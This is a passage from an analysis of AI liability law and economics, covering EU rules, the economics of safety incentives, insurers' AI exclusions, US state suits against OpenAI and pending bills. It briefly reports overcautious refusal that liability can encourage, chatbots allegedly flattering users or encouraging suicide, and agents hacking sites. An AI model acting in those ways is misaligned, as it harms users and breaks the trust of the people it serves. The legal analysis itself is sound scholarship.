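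According to Faegre Drinker, it was also unsettled in June 2026 whether victims in Germany could bring an ordinary fault claim over the same defective product. The directive preserves national claims on grounds "other than the defectiveness of a product". A manufacturer's careless design is arguably a separate ground from the defect it produces, but a company could argue that they are the same ground.

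On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back AI liability rules, and the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed with one another. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger, which she said nobody would call innovative if it exploded in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

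Both sides overlooked part of the problem. The new product rules already treat a dangerous chatbot much like a dangerous charger, so van Sparrentak's example supports a law that Europe is about to have. The AI Act doesn't compensate people who lose a job or their reputation because of an AI system, so Kokalari's rulebook doesn't replace liability. The remaining gap concerns fault claims for losses the product rules don't cover, and closing it would require the Commission to propose a new law.

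### Why hosting immunity fits generated text poorly

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, protects hosts, which are services that store information supplied by users at their request. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, if it acts quickly once it does. The protection covers many claims over posts, but two of its features make it a poor fit for a chatbot's replies.

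Whether the app is a host depends partly on who supplied the information. Jana supplied her own messages, and the app may well be a host for those. She didn't supply the character's answers or ask the app to store them. If another user had written the character's background story, the company might be a host for the story but not for the answers its model then generated in the character's voice.

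Notice also works differently for generative models. A host that receives a complaint can remove the post, but a model composes each answer when someone asks and may repeat the same accusation in new words the next day. A company could therefore comply with the letter of the rule by deleting the reported answer, without changing the model.

The immunity still protects services that pass on a model's output. When someone generates a fake nude image with Grok and posts it on X, X can claim to be a host for the post. xAI can't make that claim for generating the image, although it owns X. Similarly, under Recital 38, a platform that acts as a manufacturer is liable as one in product claims.

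An app store that merely offers the Berlin company's app has the hosting protection. It loses that protection for consumer claims if an average customer would think the store itself, or a trader it controls, was supplying the app. Even then, the store would be liable to Jana only if it failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month. The Berlin company's name and address would be enough.

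## How each rule changes what companies spend on safety

The prospect of liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent injuries. Economists have analysed that reason since the early 1970s, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the results. In the basic model, a company spends x on safety, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total expected cost to society is

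x + p(x) × h

Society does best when the sum of safety spending and expected harm is smallest. Beyond that point, another dollar of safety prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Hand's formula for the barge *Anna C* uses the same comparison. A company considers only its own costs, so it stops adding safety when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of the harm it expects to pay for. It may therefore stop too early if someone else bears part of the loss.

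### A $2 million safeguard

Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $10 million of harm over the next year. A safeguard costing $2 million would cut the expected harm to $4 million. Society should want the safeguard because it prevents $6 million of harm for $2 million. The table shows what the developer wants under four rules.

| Rule | Expected liability without the safeguard | With it | Saving | Does the developer invest? |
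|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | Only to protect its reputation |
| Strict liability for the whole loss | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Strict liability for a 30 per cent share | $3 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Fault or risk-utility rule, 30 per cent share | $3 million | $0 | $3 million | Yes, if courts identify the right safeguard |

Under immunity, developers depend on customers to reward them for being careful. Shavell finds that customers do this if they can see how risky each company's product is. If they know only the industry's average risk, no company can charge more for a safer product, so none has a reason to spend money on safety. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, such as the people a chatbot user might shoot.

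Under strict liability for the whole loss, the developer faces the same costs and benefits as society. It therefore buys the safeguard, but not any further one that would cost more than the harm it prevents.

A developer liable for 30 per cent of the harm has a weaker incentive to invest in a safeguard, because it pays the full cost and gets less than a third of the benefit. Joint and several liability restores the incentive only when the other liable parties can't pay, since otherwise the developer recovers their shares. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows a similar effect for deployers in a formal model, where the effort they put into checking AI output falls to zero as their share of the harm falls to zero.

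Under the fault rule, the same 30 per cent share gives the developer enough reason to add the safeguard, because doing so removes all of its liability, including its share of the $4 million of harm that still happens. American design-defect law mostly belongs in the fault row, because a model with every worthwhile safeguard passes the risk-utility test.

### What a fault rule asks of courts

Under strict liability for the whole loss, a court has to measure the harm, and the developer weighs the costs and benefits of precautions itself. Under a fault rule, the court must weigh them and also find out what the developer did. The legal standard tends to omit precautions that outsiders can't observe, such as how attentively staff read flagged conversations, so companies have less reason to pay for them.

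In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence but wants to ease the plaintiff's burden of proof with a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability. If a model behaved much as a criminal would, or plainly defied legitimate expectations of safety, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

The $3 million saving also depends on causation, because it assumes that a careless developer pays its share of all $10 million of harm, although the safeguard would have prevented only $6 million of it. The ordinary standard of proof can produce that result. If the safeguard would have prevented six injuries in ten, each victim can argue that it would probably have prevented hers, and all ten can win. But if a court could tell from chat logs which six it would have prevented, the developer would owe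 30 per cent of $6 million, or $1.8 million, and would again find it cheaper to do without the safeguard.

If the safeguard prevented only four injuries in ten, the victims would be in the same position as the ten families in the earlier example, and the developer might save nothing by adding it. Shavell discusses an alternative that courts have sometimes used, awarding each victim a fraction of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. The developer would then gain something by adding the weaker safeguard.

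On the other hand, the 30 per cent share may be too low. Under a fault rule a careful party owes nothing, so if the deployer and the user had both taken reasonable care, a careless developer would have to bear the whole loss. Shavell concludes that negligence works better than strict liability when several parties act independently, because each must pay for the whole loss if it alone is careless. The argument is much weaker where the other party is a gunman or a fraudster, who won't take care whatever the liability rule.

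### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Suppose the deployer could achieve the same reduction in harm for $500,000 by checking its users' ages. Making the developer pay would still prevent the harm, but at four times the cost. Guido Calabresi, a law professor, argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that judges ask which party was in the better position to weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution and act on the answer, instead of weighing them themselves.

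Shavell points out that the idea of the cheapest cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. With generative models this is often untrue. A developer can't check ages in an app it doesn't run, and a deployer using an API can't rebuild the model's refusal training. Even within a single field, the cheapest cost avoider may be unclear. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks it may be either the developer or the human adviser when financial or legal AI gives bad advice.

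*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses an economic model to examine what happens when the law puts the loss on either the developer or the operator of an AI system. The operator, such as a doctor, decides whether to follow the system's recommendation, and a wrong decision injures someone else. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but the operator can't see how much it has spent. The operator can check the recommendation at a small cost, but checking catches only some of the errors.

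If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because it can't charge for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator often checks too little. With no liability, both problems occur.

The case for developer liability grows stronger as the technology improves. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures in which a wrong decision does five times as much harm as the operator stands to gain. On those figures, operator liability produces the better overall result when the system's recommendations start out right between about 57 and 83 per cent of the time, and developer liability is better above 83 per cent. Above about 95 per cent, even a liable operator would stop checking the recommendations, so liability could only help by making the developer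 improve the system.

De Chiara and colleagues also considered a rule that makes the operator liable unless it had checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule keeps operators alert, but they sometimes check only to shift liability to the developer, and courts need proof that they checked.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that only the deployers lose money when a model causes an accident. The developer still has a reason to invest, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. The $2 million safeguard in the example would be worth $6 million to deployers who bore the whole loss. But if bargaining left the developer with only 30 per cent of that gain, it could collect just $1.8 million in extra fees, so it would leave the safeguard out. Tsoy finds that developers may underinvest for this reason, while competition usually leads deployers to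 spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

The two models make different assumptions about what customers know. Tsoy assumes deployers know how safe the AI is when they negotiate the price, but De Chiara and colleagues assume operators have to guess. They also find that if operators could see a system's accuracy, holding operators liable would give both sides the right incentives. So as independent testing of AI systems becomes more reliable, it matters less whether victims can sue the developer directly.

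*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds, in its economic model, that a weak minimum safety standard imposed only on deployers that adapt an AI model can make that AI model less safe. A suitable standard for both the original developers and these deployers can improve safety and performance together. Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect, and he attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition. In Fast Company Middle East, one of the researchers behind the earlier model cautions that it doesn't show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

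### How widely to release a model, and what to research

Under a fault rule, a developer that has bought the safeguard pays nothing for the remaining $4 million of harm, so it can ignore similar harm when it decides how widely to release its model. If a free version would earn $1 million from advertising and cause another $1.5 million of harm even with the safeguard, the developer would release it under a fault rule but not under strict liability. Shavell (1980) developed this distinction between how carefully someone acts and how much of the activity they do in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Courts could in principle call the release itself careless, but they would have to decide how much use of a chatbot is too much.

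American courts impose this broad kind of strict liability only on activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls the second condition a serious mistake, because it exempts every dangerous activity that is common. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have trouble meeting that condition, however dangerous it was.

Strict liability also rewards research into safeguards that don't exist yet. Suppose $1 million of research would probably yield a method for halving the remaining harm from $4 million to $2 million. A strictly liable developer would fund the research because success would save it $2 million. Under a fault rule, the developer doesn't pay for that harm, so preventing it would save the developer nothing, and success could raise the standard that courts expect of it afterwards.

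But strict liability can block a worthwhile release when the developer can't charge for all the good its model does. Suppose that the free version is also worth $3 million to students and other people who pay nothing for it. Society would gain $2.5 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would earn $1 million and pay $1.5 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly on this ground. A court deciding whether a company acted reasonably can count benefits to everyone, whereas strict liability makes the company pay for the harm regardless of those benefits. This argument is especially strong for free and open models, whose developers collect the smallest part of the value they create. A government could make up the difference with a subsidy, but it would have to find the money and estimate the benefits.

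### Victims who do not sue and companies that cannot pay

The calculations so far assume that every victim files a claim, but some families may never search a relative's devices as the Raines did. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that plaintiffs know much less than developers about how the models work, which makes carelessness and causation difficult to prove.

If one victim in four recovered, the safeguard would save the developer $1.5 million instead of $6 million under strict liability for the whole loss, and the developer would leave it out. Under a fault rule, the developer would still add the safeguard, because it would expect to pay a quarter of $10 million, or $2.5 million, without it and nothing with it. If the developer were also responsible for only 30 per cent of the loss, the saving under the fault rule would fall to $750,000, and it would not add the safeguard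 under either rule.

Shavell proposes multiplying damages, so that a company that pays in only one case out of four would owe four times the harm. Nobody knows the right multiplier for chatbots, because cases that never come to light can't be counted. Shavell also cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, so many smaller losses will never be worth a suit. Strict liability should bring more suits than negligence, but each should be cheaper because victims don't have to prove carelessness.

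Having few assets has a similar effect. Suppose that the $10 million represents a 10 per cent chance of a single $100 million accident, and that the safeguard cuts the chance to 4 per cent. A start-up with $25 million can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces its expected payment from $2.5 million to $1 million. That saving of $1.5 million is less than the safeguard's $2 million cost, so the start-up does not buy it. Under a fault rule, buying the safeguard frees the start-up from liability and saves it the full $2.5 million, so it does buy it. A start-up with less than $20 million would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

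The law can make a richer party liable for harm caused by a poorer one whose behaviour it can control, as it does with employers and employees. This is a good reason to let people harmed by a small deployer such as Chai recover damages from a large developer that sells it access to a model. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because their developers can no longer control what deployers do. Governments can also require companies to hold minimum assets or insurance, though *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers can influence AI developers only to the extent that the law makes those developers pay for harm.

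### Weil's case for pricing a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, up to human extinction. The threat of paying damages afterwards does little to deter a developer from taking such risks.

Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for developing the most advanced models. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.* he compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. For strict liability to apply on this basis, the activity must be uncommon. Only a few companies train such models, but a vast number of people use them, so the outcome may depend on whether a court considers training or use.

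Weil's more unusual proposal is to use punitive damages in ordinary cases to make developers pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model without a safeguard carries a 10 per cent chance of an ordinary $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The catastrophe adds $10 million of expected harm that no court will ever collect. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages to each award for the ordinary accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

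The scheme works only if the same precautions reduce both the ordinary harm and the catastrophic risk. A better self-harm filter, for example, might cut the chance of the ordinary accident from 10 per cent to 4 without making a catastrophe any less likely. The developer's expected punitive damages would still fall from $10 million to $4 million. In reply to critics, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent more of the ordinary harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. Courts would have to decide whether that was so, and also estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If they put it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the punitive award would rise from $100 million to $1 billion.

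Ramakrishnan's main reply, which applies to tort law generally, is that society relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but the prospect of being sued discourages them from investigating or disclosing what they find. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. In an earlier Lawfare article, he and two co-authors described tort law as a gap-filler until such regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability directly addresses the central policy problem, that developers do not bear the risks they create for others. He says elsewhere that most objections come from people who doubt the risk of catastrophe or the political prospects of his plan.

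Ramakrishnan's objection doesn't fit that description, since he takes the risks seriously and thinks liability alone would handle them badly. His objection is strongest against a fault rule, under which a worrying test result is evidence that the company knew of the risk. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove the company knew, but could still use the test result to help show what caused the injury. Requiring companies to run and report the tests would address the problem more directly than either rule.

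### Refusal and withdrawal

Liability can also make companies too cautious, because people sue over harmful answers and hardly ever over answers they didn't get. Suppose that refusing every question about medication would prevent $1 million of the remaining harm, but would cost the developer $300,000 in lost subscriptions and deprive its users of information worth $5 million. A developer strictly liable for the whole loss would refuse. A fault rule should protect a developer that answers, because refusing would do more harm than good, but the developer may still refuse if it doubts that a court would agree.

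Shavell shows that companies tend to overspend on care when they can't predict how a court will judge them, because extra care costs little compared with being wrongly found negligent. The size of the court's error also matters, and a moderate error can waste more money than an extreme one. Suppose a careless developer must pay the whole loss, and a $2 million safeguard would leave $4 million of harm. If courts wrongly demand $5 million of precautions, the developer will comply, because buying only the safeguard and paying for the remaining harm would cost $6 million. If courts demand $12 million, it will buy only the safeguard and pay for the remaining harm.

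Excessive caution can extend to record-keeping. Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) analyses "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape both a system's medical recommendations and the records that later liability will depend on. A chatbot company could likewise keep fewer logs or stop scoring messages for self-harm. Plaintiffs like the Raines would then lack this evidence, and users might lose the safeguard that produces it.

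In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents raise spending on safety but reduce profits, and overly strict requirements can drive the developer out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare doesn't count the harm accidents do to consumers, so it can't show whether the developer's exit would be a loss overall. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z also worries that liability could stifle competition, though as a venture capital firm it has a financial interest in AI companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* accepts that joint liability might slow innovation at smaller companies, but argues that stronger incentives for safety would justify it.

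Withdrawing a model is a mistake if the model is worth more to society than the combined cost of its safeguards and the harm that remains. In the original example, a strictly liable developer pays $6 million a year, $2 million for the safeguard and $4 million for the remaining harm. If the model brings in only $5 million a year before those costs, the developer will shut it down. That is the right outcome if nobody else benefits from the model. But if it is also worth $3 million a year to people who pay nothing for it, society loses $2 million a year when it shuts down. A fault rule would have kept the model running because the developer would pay only for the safeguard.

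## How companies have responded, and what legislators propose

In the economic models, companies spend more on safety when they expect to pay for harm. Chatbot companies have added many safeguards since families began suing them in 2024, but the timing alone doesn't show that liability was the reason.

### Changes after suits and scandals

The table sets the main changes beside the events around them.

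| Date | Company | Change | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis pop-ups, a notice after an hour's use, a stricter model for minors | Megan Garcia sued that day |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Withdrew an especially flattering version of GPT-4o | Users had mocked it |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI | Reminders to take breaks | The Raines sued three weeks later |
| Late August 2025 | Meta | Trained its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters had exposed Meta's internal chatbot rules |
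| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raines had sued in August |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | More families had sued, and regulators were asking questions |
| January 2026 | xAI | Stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok |
| January 2026 | Meta | Paused teenagers' access to its AI characters | New Mexico's case was about to go to trial |
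| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails | 42 states had subpoenaed OpenAI in June |

The sequence suggests that companies respond to pressure, but several kinds of pressure arrived together. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits had generated much of that news, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity. The two are also hard to separate in a letter that state attorneys general sent to AI companies in August 2025. The letter relied on both the leaked Meta rules and cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged suicide, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*.

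Some companies made changes before the lawsuits that might seem to have prompted them. xAI announced its main restriction on 14 January 2026, the day before St. Clair sued, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o four months before the Raines sued. But companies can also respond to suits they expect. *Garcia* had been under way for six months when OpenAI withdrew that version, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies changed their practices to prepare for possible investigations.

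Publicity alone can also prompt companies to make safer products. In late 2009, American newspapers reported that hospital CT scanners had given patients radiation overdoses. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for radiation scanners with patents for other medical devices and found that the scare spurred inventions that reduce the dose. Patients also sued over the overdoses, so the study doesn't completely isolate the effect of publicity.

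xAI's response provides a better clue. X announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that is illegal. For this part of the change, at least, the company was following the law of each place. But those laws were mostly public prohibitions, which say little about the effect of private suits for damages.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports high development costs and more than $50 million of debt. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows how much the lawsuits cost the company.

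Disney has offered $20 million for a permanent licence to the technology. American bankruptcy judges can let a buyer take assets free of the seller's old debts. If that happens here, families who haven't settled would compete with other creditors for the proceeds, while another company would go on using the technology.

### What liability did in other industries

Older industries provide better evidence because economists can compare companies or states that faced different amounts of liability. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore did this for American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), using each industry's insurance costs to measure expected liability. Research spending rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels but fell at very high levels. At the average level in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to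 sales by 15 per cent. These results don't support the claim that any liability stifles innovation, although a statistical comparison can't fully account for other differences between industries.

Galasso and Luo studied a supply chain much like the one for chatbots. A small company called Vitek made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, although the Teflon in each implant was worth only a few cents. DuPont won most of the cases, but at great expense. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

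In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' polymer patenting did not change significantly. Congress gave the suppliers statutory protection in 1998.

A developer that sells API access to a toymaker resembles DuPont. If it can be sued whenever a small customer's product fails, it may stop serving the riskier customers, and some useful products will disappear along with the dangerous ones. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, whereas selling access is a large part of a developer's business, so the developer has more reason to stay and supervise its customers. The study also counts patents, so it can't show whether the lost implants would have been safe.

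A maker's liability also affects how people use its product. A 1994 federal law ended most claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes on either side of that age. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent when the maker's liability ended. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions.

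This suits businesses that deploy a model, since a hospital that can't blame the developer may check the model's advice more carefully. It fits distressed teenagers badly, because a suicidal 16-year-old is unlikely to take more care just because his parents can't sue, whereas a pilot who expects less compensation can file a flight plan.

In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod used records of millions of American births to compare states before and after changes in their tort law. Complications of labour fell where states limited joint and several liability, and rose where they capped damages for pain and suffering. One explanation for the fall is that doctors took more care once they could no longer rely on the hospital to pay their share of damages. Joint liability for AI developers could likewise make deployers less careful. The finding on caps suggests that capping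 developers' liability could make developers less careful, because a cap reduces what the careless party pays without shifting the cost to anyone who could have prevented the harm.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers began to pull back from covering AI risks in 2025. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation, while a narrower version excludes only injuries such as defamation.

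In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion.

Insurers can bear one very large loss more easily than thousands of losses with the same cause. A fire at one factory doesn't make a fire at another more likely, but a fault in a model may appear on the same day in every product built on it. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry couldn't afford this kind of loss.

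The exclusions matter most to people harmed by small deployers. A toymaker whose insurance policy excludes generative AI can pay a judgment only from its own assets, so its victims have more reason to sue the developer.

Some specialist insurers now cover AI losses, but with conditions. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that underperform. It assesses the model first and pays only if performance drops below what it expected. In the company's example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent. It wouldn't pay if the chatbot had been 85 per cent accurate from the start. Such a policy gives a company a reason to keep its model as good as it was when tested, but does little about safeguards the model never had.

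AIUC, an American start-up that launched in July 2025, ties insurance to an audit of the customer's AI agent against a published standard. Auditing before selling a policy lets an insurer demand missing safeguards before anyone is hurt. But premiums are hard to set, because insurers normally base them on past claims and courts have not yet decided what a chatbot company owes for a death.

### The states' suits

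State governments have taken a route that avoids many of the problems bereaved families face. Early in 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over a chatbot when it sued Character.AI. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covered advertising, the treatment of minors and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

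Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts, four of them under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. To prove deception, Florida must show a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product, that a safer design existed or that the chatbot caused a particular death. The words at issue are OpenAI's own marketing, so Section 230 shouldn't apply, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

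The statements Florida challenges include that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is core to OpenAI's mission. Florida has a much stronger case against the first, because an expert can test whether the default settings protect teenagers. OpenAI will argue that the second is a general aspiration that no reasonable person would treat as a promise.

The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. How to count violations may therefore matter more than any other question in the case.

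Florida's other counts face the familiar difficulties. To prove unfairness, the state must show that the harm to consumers isn't outweighed by benefits, which is close to a risk-utility test. It also pleads strict liability for a defective design, arguing in part that the dangers outweigh the benefits of having a chatbot at all. According to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never accepted that kind of aggregate comparison. Florida's proposed alternative design is ChatGPT without the harmful features, which is much vaguer than the refusal rule and moderation flags in *Raine*. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) nevertheless expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a playbook, whether or not Florida wins.

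On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and long identical passages, and that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

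Suing separately lets each state use its own consumer law before its own jury, and one early defeat won't end the other cases. OpenAI also has to defend similar claims in nine states at once. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. OpenAI answered that its protections for teenagers lead the industry and that it wants rules for every AI company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

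A company can deal with a deception claim by changing its advertisements instead of its product. For example, OpenAI could stop calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers without changing the model. The change in advertising would still help parents somewhat. Meta's settlement shows that states can also bargain for design changes once they have a strong claim for money. But civil penalties go to the state, so a family that lost a child would still need to bring its own suit for compensation.

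### What the bills would change

Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said in October that Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it, most of which had not received a committee vote. None of the federal proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Who would pay | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Proof of a defect, missing warning or broken promise | Senate bill, 2025 |
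| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Whoever other law makes liable | An ordinary claim | Lapsed January 2025 |
| AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users | An ordinary claim | California law since January 2026 |
| RISE Act | The professional using the tool | Published documents from the developer | Senate bill, 2025 |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A crisis protocol and protections for minors | California law since January 2026 |
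| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Liability for hacking by agents | Introduced by October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would define AI systems as products and give injured people a federal claim. A design claim would still generally depend on a reasonable alternative, so families like the Raines would have to win the same argument about safeguards. The developer would be the main defendant, but a deployer would be liable for the system if it substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. The bill would also stop companies from waiving users' rights in their terms, and let states keep stricter rules. It would matter most to plaintiffs in states whose courts decide that chatbots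 are services.

Hawley's earlier bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. In December 2023, the Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. A bill like that would change little for ChatGPT's answers, which probably have no immunity anyway. It would matter more to a marketplace that lists other companies' bots. It might also remove a social network's immunity for a defamatory post that a user had polished with the network's AI tool, even if the tool added nothing unlawful. A narrower bill could deny immunity only for what the model contributed.

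Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A travel company therefore can't escape liability by saying that its agent chose to enter an airline's site. It can still say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may be nearly the same argument. The law makes no new party liable and adds no new requirements.

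Two proposals from October 2026 go further on agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when their agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). That could close the gap in which neither the user nor the agent's maker is liable when an agent enters a site. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). A House draft from Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties who never agreed to anyone's terms, such as people an agent harms, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

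### Safe harbours that ask for paperwork

The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would create a safe harbour that protects developers from liability when their tools make mistakes while doctors, lawyers and other professionals are using them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it tested the model and where the model fails, and the specification that governs the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. A developer would lose the protection for recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

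The condition for immunity concerns what developers disclose, not how well their tools perform. If one developer's tool suggests a dangerous drug dose once in 1,000 answers and another's does so once in 50, both developers get the same immunity as long as both publish accurate documents and neither is reckless.

Under Lummis's bargain, the developer of the worse tool would still lose sales if doctors could use the documents to tell the two tools apart, because they would avoid it or check its answers. De Chiara and colleagues reached the same result for operators who can see a system's accuracy. The bargain fails if the model card reports only general test scores, or if a hospital bought the tool and its doctors can't choose another. A patient could also end up with nobody to sue, because a doctor who sensibly relied on a well-documented tool may not have been careless.

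Texas already has a similar condition. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself against the state attorney general by showing that it substantially complied with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework explains how to identify and manage risks but sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers, so a company can follow it carefully and still release a poor model. The defence at least doesn't affect private suits.

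A legislature could instead demand results, for example by protecting a companion app only if an independent tester ran thousands of long simulated conversations with suicidal users and the rate of dangerous answers stayed below a fixed limit. Companies would then have a reason to improve the product, not just its documentation. But they would train for the test, and the limit could become far too lenient within a year. Regularly introducing new tests and tightening the limit as the best available model improves would help. Even then, a passing score should probably create only a presumption of care, which a family could rebut with evidence of what the company saw in its own logs.

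### Duties of care for chatbots

Under California's SB 243, an operator may run a companion chatbot only if it keeps a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Someone injured by a breach can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

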